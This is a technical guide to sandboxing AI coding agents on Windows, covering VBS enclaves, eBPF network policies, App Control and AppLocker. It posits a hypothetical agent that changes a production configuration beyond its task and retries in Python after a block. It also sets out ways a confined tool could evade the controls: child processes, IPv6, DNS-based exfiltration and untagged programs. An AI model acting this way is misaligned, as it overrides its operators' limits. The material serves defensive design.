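A hostile enclave loaded by the harness could also do harm directly. An enclave can normally write to its host's memory, so it could alter the harness's data or code and make the harness open files or send them over the network. The enclave's developer can block this access with a setting called strict memory access. The setting helps protect an enclave from bugs in its own code, but it doesn't protect the host from a hostile enclave, because that enclave's developer can choose to keep the access.

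Malicious code in an enclave would also be hidden from antivirus programs and debuggers. Microsoft's signing requirement makes it harder for an anonymous attacker to exploit this, but a signature only identifies the author and doesn't show that the code is safe.

Scripts that a model writes during a task could not run as enclaves, since each would need compiling and signing first. A developer could put a script interpreter in the enclave, but the scripts would have no direct access to files or the network, so most agent tools would be useless there. If the host process is also untrusted, it needs its own sandbox.

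### Pointers and data from the host

Most of the guidance in Watson's post covers how an enclave should handle what its host sends. The host usually passes a pointer, the address of some data in memory. The enclave can access both its own memory and the host's, so it may follow a pointer that points to the enclave's own memory.

Suppose Dana's enclave has a harmless-looking function that reports whether the key is ready. The host supplies an address, and the enclave writes the answer there. If a hostile host supplies an address inside the enclave, the enclave overwrites part of its own memory. Watson shows how a host could use a function like this to change where an enclave stores its secret, and so gain control of it. The enclave must therefore check that every address from the host lies outside its own memory, including any addresses within the data it receives.

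The enclave must also copy the data into its own memory before checking it. If Dana's enclave checked the approval for an update that was still in the host's memory, the host could replace the update between the check and the signature, and the enclave would then sign a file it had not checked.

While an enclave function waits for the host to complete a request, such as reserving memory, the host can also call the enclave again and change data that the function is still using. A critical section, a common Windows lock, does not prevent this because a thread that already holds it can acquire it again. Watson recommends avoiding these nested calls or using a slim reader/writer lock, which a thread cannot acquire again while holding it.

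Since March 2025, developers have been able to turn on strict memory access, which prevents many pointer mistakes. The enclave must then copy data in or out through two functions instead of using the host's memory directly. Microsoft's *VBS enclave tooling*, a code generator and library for C++ and Rust, turns the setting on by default in release builds. It is off in debug builds, so developers should also test the release version. The generator writes the code that passes data between the host and enclave, which leaves fewer places for a developer to forget a check.

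These tools don't remove the need for careful review. *A Tale of Two Worlds*, a study of several enclave systems, found that checking pointers was not enough and that even code in Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors, could have exploitable flaws at this boundary.

Windows' own enclave code has had such flaws too. STAR Labs' *Windows Virtualization-Based Security (VBS) Enclave* (2026) describes a pointer flaw from January 2026 that let a local attacker gain extra privileges. In April, STAR Labs listed another that let an attacker with high privileges bypass a security feature.

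In September, Microsoft fixed a flaw in the enclave that SmartScreen, a Windows security feature, uses to warn people who type their Windows password into an unsafe place. Capstone Technologies Group's *Four-Byte Write Bug Lets Researchers Run Code in Windows SmartScreen Enclave* (2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Doyensec used the flaw to run their own code inside the enclave. They did not show that they could read a password, and Microsoft knew of no attacks. The flaw began with a function that skipped an address check when the host called it a second time. Microsoft's update fixed its own enclave, but if Dana's enclave had a similar flaw, Dana would have to find and fix it.

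### What an enclave costs to write and run

An enclave can call few Windows functions directly. Microsoft lists fewer than a hundred in the main system library for enclaves, mostly for memory, locks, sealing and attestation. A separate library provides cryptography. Enclaves have no functions for opening files or using the network, so the host has to do both. To protect an existing tool, a developer therefore has to separate the few operations that need the secret from the rest of the program.

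During development, you can sign an enclave with a self-signed certificate if the PC has test signing turned on. An enclave that will run on other people's PCs needs a certificate from Trusted Signing, Microsoft's online signing service. Using the service adds an account and a release step that an ordinary script doesn't need.

Debugging an enclave requires one setting in the DLL and another when the host creates the enclave. A debugger attached to the host can then stop inside the enclave's functions and examine its data. An attacker could do the same, so Microsoft warns developers never to ship an enclave that allows debugging. A server that relies on attestation reports should reject any report that shows the enclave is in debug mode.

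Pulapaka puts the extra time for a call into VTL1 at "fractions of a millisecond" but gives no measurements. At half a millisecond per call, 300 signatures would add only 0.15 seconds. A program that made a million calls would add more than eight minutes, so it should do more work in each call.

The Windows version requirements are a greater obstacle. Enclaves now require Windows 11 build 26100.2314 or later (version 24H2 or newer) or Windows Server 2025. Microsoft's newer development tools need build 26100.3916. VBS and memory integrity, a feature that uses VBS to check code before it runs in the kernel, must also be on. Many PCs have memory integrity off, but *Microsoft Will Soon Enable Memory Integrity Protection on Eligible Windows 11 PCs* (Giret, 2026) reported in September that Microsoft was preparing to turn it on for more of them.

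In April 2025, Microsoft deprecated enclaves on Windows 11 version 23H2 and earlier. An enclave with the older type of signature still works there until its developer has to re-sign it, after which Microsoft supports it only on 24H2 and later. Any code change requires a new signature, so developers can't deliver security fixes to users on the older versions. Neowin's *Microsoft is making Windows 11 23H2, 22H2 less secure than 24H2* quotes a similar notice for Windows Server 2022 and earlier.

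Dana may not need to write an enclave. Microsoft's *Advancing key protection in Windows 11 using Virtualization-Based Security (VBS)* describes how a program can use Windows' standard cryptography functions to create a key that VBS protects from theft, even by an administrator. This takes much less work than writing an enclave and, according to Microsoft, has a negligible effect on performance. Malware that can use the key could still request a signature on the wrong file, just as it could from a simple enclave. Writing an enclave makes more sense if Dana wants it to check an approval before signing, or to process other data that the host must not see.

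## eBPF for Windows and verified programs in the kernel

Suppose Dana's build tool has to download packages from one company server and should connect to nothing else. A check in the kernel could enforce this, but it usually requires a driver, and a bug in a driver can crash the PC or give an attacker control of it. eBPF lets a developer add a small program to the kernel with less risk, because a verifier must first prove that the program always finishes and stays within its own memory.

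Linux developers first used eBPF (originally short for "extended Berkeley Packet Filter") to filter network packets. eBPF for Windows is Microsoft's project to run eBPF programs on Windows. Each program attaches to a hook, a fixed point where the kernel calls it when an event occurs, such as a new network connection. At some hooks, the program's return value determines whether the event may go ahead.

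The verifier protects the kernel from the policy program. It does not check the tool, which can still do anything its token allows except the actions that the policy program blocks.

### One address for one process

This program lets a listed process connect to one IPv4 address and refuses all others:

```c
struct {
    __uint(type, BPF_MAP_TYPE_HASH);
    __type(key, uint32_t);      // process ID
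    __type(value, uint32_t);    // permitted IPv4 address
    __uint(max_entries, 256);
} agent_rules SEC(".maps");

SEC("cgroup/connect4")
int check_connection(bpf_sock_addr_t *ctx)
{
    uint32_t pid = bpf_sock_addr_get_current_pid_tgid(ctx) >> 32;
    uint32_t *permitted = bpf_map_lookup_elem(&agent_rules, &pid);

    if (permitted == NULL)
        return BPF_SOCK_ADDR_VERDICT_PROCEED_SOFT;
    if (ctx->user_ip4 == *permitted)
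        return BPF_SOCK_ADDR_VERDICT_PROCEED_SOFT;
    return BPF_SOCK_ADDR_VERDICT_REJECT;
}
```

`agent_rules` is a map, a table that the eBPF program and an ordinary application can both use. A privileged service working for the harness starts the tool suspended, adds the tool's process ID and the package server's address to the map, then lets the tool run. If the service added the entry later, the tool could connect elsewhere first.

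When the tool tries to open a connection, the kernel calls `check_connection`. The program gets the ID of the calling process and looks it up in the map. Dana's browser has no entry, so its connections proceed as usual. The tool has one, so the program compares the requested address with the permitted one and rejects the connection if they differ. The check runs before the connection opens, so the tool can't use the connection to send a stolen password to another address.

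The return values control the Windows Filtering Platform (WFP), which also enforces Windows firewall rules. Microsoft's *ebpf_nethooks.h File Reference* defines a rejection as a hard block and lists two kinds of approval. After a soft permit, another filter, such as a company firewall rule, can still block the connection. A hard permit can prevent other filters from blocking it, so a policy meant only to restrict a tool should use a soft permit. Windows treats any undefined return value as a rejection.

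The permitted address is stored in the map, so the service can change it without rebuilding the program. Tool code must not have access to the map, or it could delete its own entry.

### From C source to a hook

On a PC that protects kernel code with the hypervisor, the policy has to become a signed driver before it can run. eBPF for Windows' *Native Code Generation of eBPF and signed PE Images* describes the stages:

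1. The developer compiles the C source with Clang, a standard compiler. The output is eBPF bytecode, a list of simple instructions for an imaginary processor with eleven registers.
2. A conversion tool called `bpf2c` passes the bytecode to PREVAIL, the verifier. If PREVAIL cannot prove the program safe, the build stops.
3. `bpf2c` translates the bytecode back into C, with one operation for each instruction. The new C code looks nothing like the original, because it follows the bytecode that PREVAIL has just checked.
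4. An ordinary C compiler and linker combine this code with a standard driver skeleton to produce a `.sys` file, the usual format for a Windows driver.
5. The developer gets the driver signed.
6. Windows loads the driver, which registers with the eBPF runtime in the kernel. The runtime checks for proof that verification succeeded.
7. An application asks the runtime to load the program. The runtime fills in the addresses of the maps and of any helper functions, the kernel functions that eBPF programs may call. The application then attaches the program to the connect hook.

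Microsoft's *Towards debuggability and secure deployments of eBPF programs on Windows* (2022) traces the build of a program that prints "Hello World!". The program compiles to 12 bytecode instructions, which are then translated into C. For example, the instruction that sets register `r0` to zero becomes `r0 = IMMEDIATE(0);`.

The translation and signing are necessary because of memory integrity, which Microsoft also calls hypervisor-protected code integrity (HVCI). eBPF for Windows can also use a just-in-time (JIT) compiler, which produces machine code when an application loads a program, writes the code into kernel memory, and then marks that memory as executable. When memory integrity is on, the secure kernel in VTL1 verifies the signature of each page of kernel code before allowing it to run. JIT-compiled code has no signature, so the secure kernel does not make it executable.

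An interpreter could run the bytecode without producing machine code, but Microsoft decided that an interpreter inside the kernel was too risky for production and enabled it only in builds without a production signature. So the native driver is the practical choice on any PC with memory integrity on.

### How PREVAIL checks a program

PREVAIL uses abstract interpretation, which analyzes a program using descriptions of possible values instead of actual values. It records what each register could contain after each instruction. For a pointer, it records the memory region the pointer refers to and its possible offsets from the start of that region.

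Consider a five-line program that uses a number from an event to pick one byte from a 16-byte table:

| Line | Program | What PREVAIL knows afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `i` = a number from the event | `i` could be anything |
| 2 | If `i` is below 0, exit | `i` is at least 0 |
| 3 | If `i` is above 15, exit | `i` is between 0 and 15 |
| 4 | `p` = start of the table + `i` | `p` is 0 to 15 bytes from the start |
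| 5 | Read one byte at `p` | The read stays inside the table |

Without line 3, `i` has no useful upper limit, so `p` could point far beyond the table, to memory that belongs to another part of the kernel. PREVAIL therefore rejects the program at line 5, even if the events never contain a number above 15, because nothing in the program guarantees that they won't. For an eight-byte read, line 3 would have to exit if `i` was above 8, because the read would have to start no more than 8 bytes into the table.

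The policy program needs a similar check. A map lookup returns a null pointer if the key isn't in the map, and reading through a null pointer could crash the kernel. If Dana deleted the line that tests `permitted` for `NULL`, PREVAIL would reject the program and the build would fail. In an example from Microsoft, the developer's editor shows the source line where a pointer could be null.

Simple ranges aren't enough when the size of a region varies, as it does with network packets. Suppose a program writes eight bytes at an offset `x` in a packet that ends at `end`. PREVAIL must verify that `x + 8 ≤ end` before either value is known. It therefore also uses a method called the Zone domain, which records limits on the difference between two values in the form `X − Y ≤ C`, where `C` is a constant. Here the limit is `x − end ≤ −8`.

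*Simple and Precise Static Analysis of Untrusted Linux Kernel Extensions* (Gershuni, Amit and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of the original version of PREVAIL on 192 Linux programs. With ranges alone, PREVAIL could not verify 64 of them, but with Zone it verified all but one. The slowest check took 5.2 seconds. That prototype is now seven years old, and most of the programs had already passed Linux's own verifier, so the test provides little evidence about programs that developers had given up on.

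PREVAIL also merges execution paths where they meet, whereas the Linux verifier of that time followed each possible path separately. A loop with `N` branches in its body and `i` repetitions can have `Nⁱ` paths, so two branches and 20 repetitions give more than a million. Merging keeps the work manageable, but if a variable is 2 on one path and 12 on the other, PREVAIL records a range from 2 to 12. That range includes values the variable can't have, such as 7, so PREVAIL may reject a safe program.

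The 2019 prototype could check memory use inside loops but could not prove that a loop would end. Microsoft's *Progress on making eBPF work on Windows* (2021) reported that the Windows project supported loops. By 2022, Microsoft said that verification also proved that a program ends within a set number of instructions.

Gershuni and colleagues considered the prototype's memory use unacceptable for a verifier inside the kernel. Windows avoids this problem by running PREVAIL outside the kernel. In the design Microsoft (2021) first announced, PREVAIL ran in a protected process on the user's PC. For native drivers, it runs on the build machine.

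False rejections are still a nuisance on Linux. *Keel* (2026) discusses systems that let developers supply their own proof that a program is safe when the Linux verifier cannot find one. It also introduces a formally verified program that checks these proofs in the kernel.

A wrongly accepted program is dangerous because it runs with the kernel's full access. *eBPF Security in the Wild* (2026), a study of Linux, warns that even a correctly accepted program can be unsafe if the JIT compiler then changes what it does. In a native Windows driver, `bpf2c` and the C compiler take the place of the JIT compiler, so a serious bug in either could make a program unsafe after PREVAIL has accepted it. PREVAIL also doesn't check the code of the helper functions.

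### Gaps in the network policy

A safe program can still enforce the wrong policy. `check_connection` never harms the kernel, but a tool could get around it in several ways.

The most obvious way around a filter based on process IDs is to start another process. Each child process has its own ID, so if the tool starts `curl.exe`, a standard download program, the eBPF program finds no entry for it in the map and lets it connect anywhere. On Linux, the equivalent hook covers every process in a chosen control group, or cgroup (Engineering Everything with eBPF, *CGroup Socket Address*). The Windows hook keeps "cgroup" in its name for compatibility, but it does not automatically cover a tool's child processes. Seal (2022) describes the hook's optional scope as a network compartment, a separate set of network settings.

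A better design would run the tool in its own logon session and have the policy look up the logon ID instead of the process ID. Child processes normally stay in their parent's session, so the same rule would cover them. Microsoft's *ebpf_structs.h File Reference* lists a helper that returns the logon ID and another that returns a process start key. Windows can reuse process IDs, so a policy that identifies individual processes should use the start key, which is unique to each process.

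The program also covers only IPv4. Dana would have to attach a second program to the `connect6` hook, or the tool could reach other servers over IPv6.

If the program isn't loaded, Windows makes no eBPF check and the tool can connect wherever its other limits allow. The harness should confirm that the program is attached before it starts any tools, because the hook checks new connections and a tool could keep using one it already had. The harness should also stop the tools if the service that manages the program fails. The application can pin the program to keep it available after the application exits.

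The tool could also get another process to connect for it. If it runs with Dana's ordinary token, it could alter the memory of Dana's browser and send data from there. Even a well-confined tool can usually ask Windows to look up a website's address. A separate Windows service normally sends that request, so hostile code could leak a password by hiding a few characters of it in each name it looks up. The policy therefore has to be combined with a sandbox around the tool and some control over these lookups.

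For one fixed address, Dana may be better off with firewall rules scoped to the tool's account or package SID. They cover child processes and don't need another driver. eBPF is more useful when the decision depends on several changing facts, or when the program has to redirect a connection.

Even if a tool doesn't use MXC's proxy setting, an eBPF program at the connect hook can redirect its connections by replacing the requested address with the proxy's. The program can also attach information for the proxy, such as the original destination.

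### Hooks on Windows and on Linux

The table lists the hooks in Microsoft's current reference pages, apart from one that Microsoft uses only for testing.

| Hook | When the kernel calls the program | Can the program refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| XDP | A network packet arrives | Yes, by dropping the packet |
| Bind | A process claims or releases a local port | Yes, when it claims one; the program can also change the port |
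| Connect | A process opens a TCP connection, or sends UDP data to a new address | Yes |
| Accept | A TCP connection or UDP data arrives from a new address | Yes |
| Socket operations | A connection opens or closes | No, it only reports |
| Network events | A Windows network component reports an event | Microsoft describes only the handling of events |
| Process | A process starts or ends | Uncertain |

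The process hook belongs to a separate extension, which developers can use to "gather data and influence policy of the OS", according to Microsoft's *NTOS eBPF Extensions*. That description doesn't establish that an eBPF program can stop another program from starting, so developers should test this capability before relying on it.

None of these hooks covers opening, reading, changing or deleting a file. Linux has far more program types, described in *eBPF Program Types* from Engineering Everything with eBPF. Linux Security Modules (LSM) programs can refuse file access and program launches, while kprobe and tracepoint programs can observe activity throughout the Linux kernel. Windows has no equivalent eBPF program types. Dana therefore still needs an ACL or MXC's file rules, rather than eBPF, to let the tool read the production configuration but not change it.

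### Comparison with a network filter driver

Security companies have long written WFP drivers to filter traffic on Windows. Such a driver can block the same connections as `check_connection`, and it can do much more, such as inspecting the data a tool sends, because it has access to the whole kernel. A driver can also stop a process from starting by setting an error status in a routine that Windows calls at launch, as Microsoft's *CreateProcessNotifyEx routine* explains.

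The same access makes driver mistakes dangerous. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update to driver software from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows PCs around the world. Scorpio Software's *Introduction to eBPF for Windows* uses that incident to argue for eBPF, whose programs can't call arbitrary kernel functions.

eBPF would not have removed every risk of that kind. The eBPF runtime and the extensions that provide its hooks are themselves ordinary drivers, and PREVAIL does not verify them. But many policies can share them, so Microsoft can test and repair one set of drivers instead of relying on every company to write its own safely. A developer whose policy needs only an address and a process ID has little reason to write a full filter driver, provided that the runtime is available on the PCs where the policy will run.

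### Release status and signing

That condition is still a problem. Microsoft's *eBPF for Windows* calls the project a "work-in-progress". When Scorpio Software wrote its introduction, the newest version was 0.20, which required developers to put Windows into test-signing mode. That mode is reasonable on a spare machine but not on Dana's everyday PC, because it would let malware with administrator rights load a self-signed driver.

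In an older project discussion, *Production readiness for eBPF on windows*, a developer said the project had not yet published binaries signed by Microsoft. Anyone considering eBPF should check whether the current release includes production-signed drivers for the runtime. The policy's own driver also needs a production signature, obtained through the normal Windows driver process. Each change to the program's code, though not to its maps, therefore has to wait for an outside service.

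Support from other developers is also at an early stage. The April 2025 release of a Go library for managing eBPF, *Initial Windows Support* (2025), could load native Windows drivers but required a build newer than version 0.20.0. Tetragon, a security tool that uses eBPF to monitor and restrict programs, gained a Windows preview that year, according to Cilium's *Tetragon an end of year 2025 reflection*.

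### Production use in Azure

Microsoft uses eBPF for Windows in production for a task that closely resembles Dana's policy. A virtual machine in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, can request information about itself from a special network address, including tokens that give access to other cloud services. Previously, any program in the virtual machine could make that request, so an attacker could trick a legitimate program into fetching a token, which is another form of the confused deputy attack.

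The Metadata Security Protocol restricts these requests. Redmond Magazine's *Microsoft Rolls Out Metadata Security Protocol (MSP)* (2025) explains that eBPF intercepts them in the kernel and an ordinary program, the Guest Proxy Agent, lets only authorised processes through. The agent cryptographically signs each approved request so the service can recognise it. Microsoft calls the model "default-closed", meaning a process has no access unless a rule grants it. `check_connection`, by contrast, lets through any process that isn't in its map.

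According to Microsoft's *Troubleshoot MSP*, Azure automatically installs the agent and eBPF on Windows virtual machines that use the protocol. Microsoft supports it on 64-bit Intel and AMD versions of Windows 10 or later and Windows Server 2019 to 2025. This is good evidence that the network hooks work in production, but not that a small company could easily deploy its own policy, because Microsoft controls the virtual machines, the drivers and their signatures.

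### Speed

Gershuni and colleagues say eBPF on Linux has "essentially zero overhead", but their experiments measured the verifier, not the programs it approved. Microsoft's introduction to native drivers gives no timings either. `check_connection` should add little delay, since it does one map lookup for each new connection and nothing for the data that follows. A program at the XDP hook runs for every incoming packet, so even a small delay could matter during a large download. Redirecting connections to a proxy will probably add more delay than the eBPF program, so a developer should time a typical package installation with and without the proxy.

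## App Control, AppLocker and the choice of which code may run

An eBPF program can check a tool's connections while the tool runs. App Control for Business and AppLocker act earlier, using a list of approved code to decide whether Windows may start a program or load a library. Microsoft's *Application Control for Windows* argues that antivirus software alone can't keep up with the thousands of new malicious files that appear every day, so a company may do better to allow only software it trusts.

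A program that App Control or AppLocker allows still runs with its normal rights, so an approved file-search tool could delete the website's repository. A sandbox such as AppContainer can limit what approved code can reach.

App Control and AppLocker therefore offer little protection when a model makes a mistake with an approved tool. They are more useful against a malicious third-party tool that is a separate program, or a program that the agent downloads because of an injected instruction.

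### From launch to a decision

Suppose Dana's harness tries to start `resize.exe`, an image tool that came with a stranger's MCP server. With an App Control policy in force, the launch goes like this:

1. The harness asks Windows to start the program. Before the kernel maps the file into memory as code, it passes the file to its code integrity component, which holds the policy.
2. This component computes the file's hash and looks for a digital signature. The signature can be in the file itself or in a catalogue, a separate signed list of file hashes.
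3. It goes through the policy's deny rules. A match ends the check, and the program doesn't start.
4. It goes through the allow rules. A rule can name the certificate that signed the file, the file's exact hash, the folder it is in, or details such as its original name and version.
5. If no rule matches, the component looks for a mark from a managed installer. This is a program, usually a company's software deployment service, that the policy trusts to install other programs. Windows marks the files it writes. A policy can also accept files with a good reputation in Microsoft's cloud service, the Intelligent Security Graph.
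6. If nothing has approved the file, the kernel refuses to run it and records the refusal in a log. Otherwise `resize.exe` starts, and the kernel makes the same check on each library it loads.

The kernel runs the check before any of the tool's code runs, so the tool cannot interfere with it. The check also covers drivers, so a policy has to approve any driver Dana adds, including one built from an eBPF program.

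### A few lines of policy

An administrator writes an App Control policy in XML. This extract shows two options and two file rules:

```xml
<Rules>
  <Rule><Option>Enabled:UMCI</Option></Rule>
  <Rule><Option>Enabled:Audit Mode</Option></Rule>
</Rules>
<FileRules>
  <Allow ID="ID_ALLOW_NODE" FriendlyName="Node.js"
         FilePath="C:\Program Files\nodejs\*" />
  <Deny ID="ID_DENY_MSHTA" FriendlyName="HTML application host"
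        FileName="mshta.exe"
        MinimumFileVersion="65535.65535.65535.65535" />
</FileRules>
```

Without the UMCI (user mode code integrity) option, the policy covers only drivers. In audit mode, Windows logs the programs it would have blocked but lets them run, so an administrator can find mistakes before removing the audit mode option. The allow rule approves everything in the Node.js program folder. The deny rule blocks `mshta.exe`, an old Windows program for running scripts in web pages. Its high version number makes the rule cover every version.

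A working policy also has to link the rules to programs or drivers and allow Windows' own code to run, so most administrators start from one of Microsoft's templates.

A folder rule would be easy to abuse if the agent could write to the folder. According to Microsoft, App Control by default accepts a folder rule only if non-administrators can't change the files. `C:\Program Files` normally meets that condition. `C:\Tools\node`, the folder in the earlier MXC policy, probably doesn't, given the permissions Windows usually sets at the root of the C: drive. In that case, a rule for it would have no effect until Dana corrected the folder's permissions. An option turns this check off, but then any tool that can write to the folder can add programs that App Control will allow to run.

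### How AppLocker differs

AppLocker is the older of the two. It uses a driver and a Windows service called Application Identity, and an administrator has to make sure the service is running.

| | App Control | AppLocker |
|---|---|---|
| Where the check on a program runs | In the kernel's code integrity component | In a driver that works with a Windows service |
| Covers drivers | Yes | No |
| Rules that differ by user | No, a policy applies to the whole computer | Yes, by user or group |
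| Covers batch files (`.bat` and `.cmd`) | Not directly | Yes |
| Microsoft's commitment | Serviced security feature | Defence in depth, security fixes only |

Microsoft's *What Is AppLocker?* confirms that AppLocker rules can apply to specific users or groups, which could be useful for an agent. Codex runs its commands under its own Windows accounts, so a company could use AppLocker to stop those accounts from running a deployment program that Dana still needs. App Control would have to block the program for Dana as well.

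Relying on that rule against hostile code would be risky, though. Microsoft's *AppLocker* page says AppLocker is "not considered a defensible Windows security feature" and recommends App Control for robust protection. Microsoft has also stopped investing in AppLocker apart from security fixes.

AppLocker's script rules are supposed to put unapproved PowerShell scripts into a restricted mode. According to Patch My PC, a company that makes software for updating applications, a fault let these scripts run without restriction on Windows 11 version 24H2 and Windows Server 2025. An administrator who still uses AppLocker to restrict scripts should test it on every version of Windows in the company.

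### When an approved program runs new text

These checks work well for a program that arrives as a file of machine code. However, agents do much of their work by writing scripts, which are text. The code that Windows loads is the interpreter, such as PowerShell or Python, which reads the script and carries it out. If the policy approves the interpreter, the kernel's check passes regardless of what the script contains.

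Windows can detect when a program loads a library, because programs do that through a few well-known functions. But when Python opens a file, the kernel can't detect whether Python will run the contents or only display them. App Control therefore relies on the interpreter to help enforce its policy on scripts. Microsoft's *Script enforcement with App Control for Business* describes how the interpreter, which Microsoft calls a script host, queries App Control about whether a script may run. App Control returns a result based on the policy, and what happens next depends on the script host.

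The policy check is thus outside the tool's process, but the enforcement is inside it. What happens next depends on the script host:

- PowerShell runs an unapproved script in a restricted mode.
- The older Windows script hosts, `wscript.exe` and `cscript.exe`, refuse to run it.
- `mshta.exe` refuses to run any code at all while a policy with script enforcement is active.
- The command prompt, `cmd.exe`, runs batch files without asking, but the kernel checks each program that a batch file starts.
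- Many Python and Java interpreters never ask, so a policy that approves one of them also approves every script it is given.

App Control logs a refused script as "blocked" even when PowerShell then runs it in the restricted mode, so administrators can wrongly conclude that it never ran.

### PowerShell's Constrained Language Mode

PowerShell scripts can normally use .NET, Microsoft's code library, and through it almost any Windows function. They can therefore do most of what a compiled program can, so approving PowerShell without restrictions would make a list of approved programs nearly pointless. Constrained Language Mode removes the parts of the language that give this access. A constrained script can still use variables, loops and most ordinary commands, but it can't call most .NET methods, define new types, or create most COM objects, which let one program control another. Microsoft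 also disables a command for attaching to other PowerShell sessions, because it could expose their data or run code in them.

These limits can break harmless scripts in confusing ways. Patch My PC investigated a script that failed with an error that "the term 'l'" was not a recognised command. Its staff suspected that the cause was a blocked .NET method for decoding text. A model given the same error could easily spend several attempts correcting the wrong line.

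A script that the policy approves, usually by its signature, can use the full PowerShell language. So can approved modules (libraries), but each must list by name the functions it offers. A module that uses a wildcard in that list fails to load.

Many harnesses send PowerShell a command as text instead of saving a script first. App Control constrains interactive PowerShell too, but it does so for everyone on the PC, including Dana. The only way to restore the full language in Dana's terminal is to turn off script enforcement in every policy, which also restores it for the agent.

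A harness shouldn't try to run its commands in Constrained Language Mode without application control. The PowerShell team designed the mode to work with system-wide application control (Microsoft, 2017). A setting meant for testing turns the mode on alone, but an attacker can easily turn it off again. The setting doesn't affect a real App Control policy.

### Python and Node.js

*PEP 578* (Dower, 2018) proposed a function that the Python interpreter uses to open any file it is about to run, and Python has included it since version 3.8. A company can attach its own code to this function to ask Windows to approve the file. Without such code, as in the standard version of Python, the function just opens the file.

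Dower never intended the standard version to do more. In his announcement, carried by the technology news site LWN, he explains that a company would combine the normal Python library with its own `python.exe` that added the security features, and would have to build, sign and update that program itself. Even then, the special function handles only files. A running script can assemble more code as text and execute it, and to catch that, the company needs a second kind of hook that reports events inside the interpreter. Dower measured how those reporting points affect Python's speed when nothing is attached to them, and most benchmarks ran between 5% faster and 5% slower.

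Dower doesn't consider a stricter Python a realistic alternative. Every past attempt to sandbox Python from within had failed, because ordinary programs need the same abilities that an attacker would misuse. For instance, Python must be able to compile text to import a module from its source code.

Node.js, which builds Dana's website, has no working check of this kind. A Microsoft engineer proposed adding one in August 2024 (rdw-msft, 2024, *src*). If an administrator turned it on in the policy, Node would check each script or module with App Control before loading it. A second setting would block code typed directly into Node or passed on the command line.

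The proposal's draft documentation, Node.js' *Code Integrity*, calls the feature "an additional safety belt, not a strict security boundary", since Node's developers assume that the code Node runs is trusted. A reviewer asked whether the change also covered scripts that turn text into code while they run. A file could also change between the check and the moment Node reads it, so Microsoft tells script hosts to check a file they already have open and never to reuse an old result. Minutes of the project's security team (Node.js, 2025) record such timing problems and show that the team dropped the proposal from its agenda as stale. The proposal was still open in April 2026.

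Dana might gain little from it anyway. The developer of a Node application would create a signed catalogue containing the hash of every file. A catalogue like this suits a finished product, but a coding agent may change a dozen files in a minute, and each change would make it out of date.

### One task written three ways

Suppose the agent decides that the quickest way to finish its work on the website is to change the production configuration. It writes code for this in the repository, first as a PowerShell script, then as a Python script, and then as a small C program that it compiles. None of the three is signed. The company's App Control policy allows PowerShell, Python and the compiler, and has script enforcement on.

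| What the agent writes | What App Control decides | What happens | Does the configuration change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PowerShell script | Tells PowerShell that the script isn't approved | It runs in Constrained Language Mode | Yes |
| Python script | Approves `python.exe` and hears nothing about the script | It runs without restriction | Yes |
| Compiled program | Finds no rule that approves the new file | It doesn't start | No |

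The PowerShell script succeeds because changing a text file takes only ordinary commands, which Constrained Language Mode permits. The mode would have stopped a PowerShell script that needed to call Windows functions directly, for example to read another program's memory, but the Python script could make such calls.

The compiled program fails only because it is new and unsigned. The harness reports the error to the model, and a capable model may well respond by writing the same thing in Python. A coding agent is supposed to change its approach after an error, so this needn't be an attempt at evasion. A file rule in AppContainer or MXC would have blocked all three, because it protects the configuration no matter which program tries to access it.

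A careless policy could also allow the compiled program to run. If the company made the harness or the build system a managed installer, Windows would mark the files that installer wrote as trusted, including the agent's program. A signing service that signs whatever the agent sends it could have the same effect.

The company could block Python altogether, which may be sensible for an office assistant that only edits documents. But a coding agent can do very little without interpreters. The alternatives are to sandbox the interpreter and to examine what it runs using AMSI, Windows' interface for scanning scripts.

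### Labels that firewall rules can match

App Control can also label processes without blocking any. An AppID tagging policy uses the same kinds of rules to tag matching programs, but lets all others run untagged, according to Microsoft's *AppId Tagging Feature Overview*. Windows puts the tag in the process's token. A firewall rule can then apply to every process with that tag, as Microsoft's *Windows Firewall rules* describes, so an administrator can cover all of one publisher's programs without listing each path.

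This looks like a partial answer to the problem OpenAI had with Codex, whose early sandbox had no identity that a firewall rule could match. The tag depends on which program is running, not on who started it, so a rule for the agent's Git would also affect Dana's. A harness could avoid this by keeping its own copies of Git and Python in a protected folder and having the policy tag programs in that folder.

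Another problem is that a child process may not inherit its parent's tag. According to Microsoft, Windows tags a process when its program passes the policy, and Microsoft's *Testing and Debugging AppId Tagging Policies* doesn't mention inheritance. It is safest to assume that a child gets the tag only if its own program passes. The same guide shows how to read a running process's tag with a debugger, so a developer can start a child from a tagged tool and check whether the child has the tag.

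If children don't inherit the tag, a tagged tool could get around a blocking rule by starting an untagged program, just as it could with the eBPF filter based on process IDs. Blocking all outgoing traffic by default and allowing only tagged programs is safer, because a program that someone forgot to tag then has no connection. SpyNetGirl's *Firewall Sentinel* documents a free tool that sets up Windows this way. The tool has to make exceptions for the Windows kernel and for `svchost.exe`, the program that hosts many Windows services. Blocking by default also affects the whole PC, so Dana's video calls would stop working until somebody approved the program that makes them.

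Tags work only for `.exe` files, and a program that was already running has to restart before it gets one. An interpreter's tag covers every script it runs. For a single agent's tools, a firewall rule for their account or package SID is usually simpler.

### The cost of keeping a list

App Control checks code when it loads, not each time the code opens a file or sends data, so it should add little delay to a program that runs for more than a moment. The delay will be more noticeable in a build that starts thousands of short processes. Published timings are scarce, but Microsoft's *Creating your App Control AppId Tagging Policies* says that a tagging policy which leaves out the programs that come with Windows causes "significant performance regressions, especially during boot". SpyNetGirl adds broad rules for every file type except `.exe` to its tagging policies, so that the kernel can finish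 those checks sooner. A developer can measure the effect on a particular project by timing its build before and after applying the policy.

The larger cost is the work of keeping the list. On an office PC with the same ten programs from one year to the next, that is manageable. A developer's PC produces new programs all day. Each time Dana compiles a test program, its hash changes. JavaScript packages often include compiled programs or libraries, many without a signature, and they sit inside the repository, where the agent can write. None of the usual rules suits such files:

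| Rule for the repository's programs | Drawback |
|---|---|
| Approve each hash | Dana needs a new rule after every build or package update |
| Approve the folder, with the check on its permissions turned off | The agent's own compiled programs will run too |
| Approve the company's signing certificate | Every build needs signing, and the agent mustn't be able to sign what it likes |

A company could instead build and test code inside a virtual machine and apply the strict policy only to the Windows host. The virtual machine then has to isolate whatever the agent compiles.

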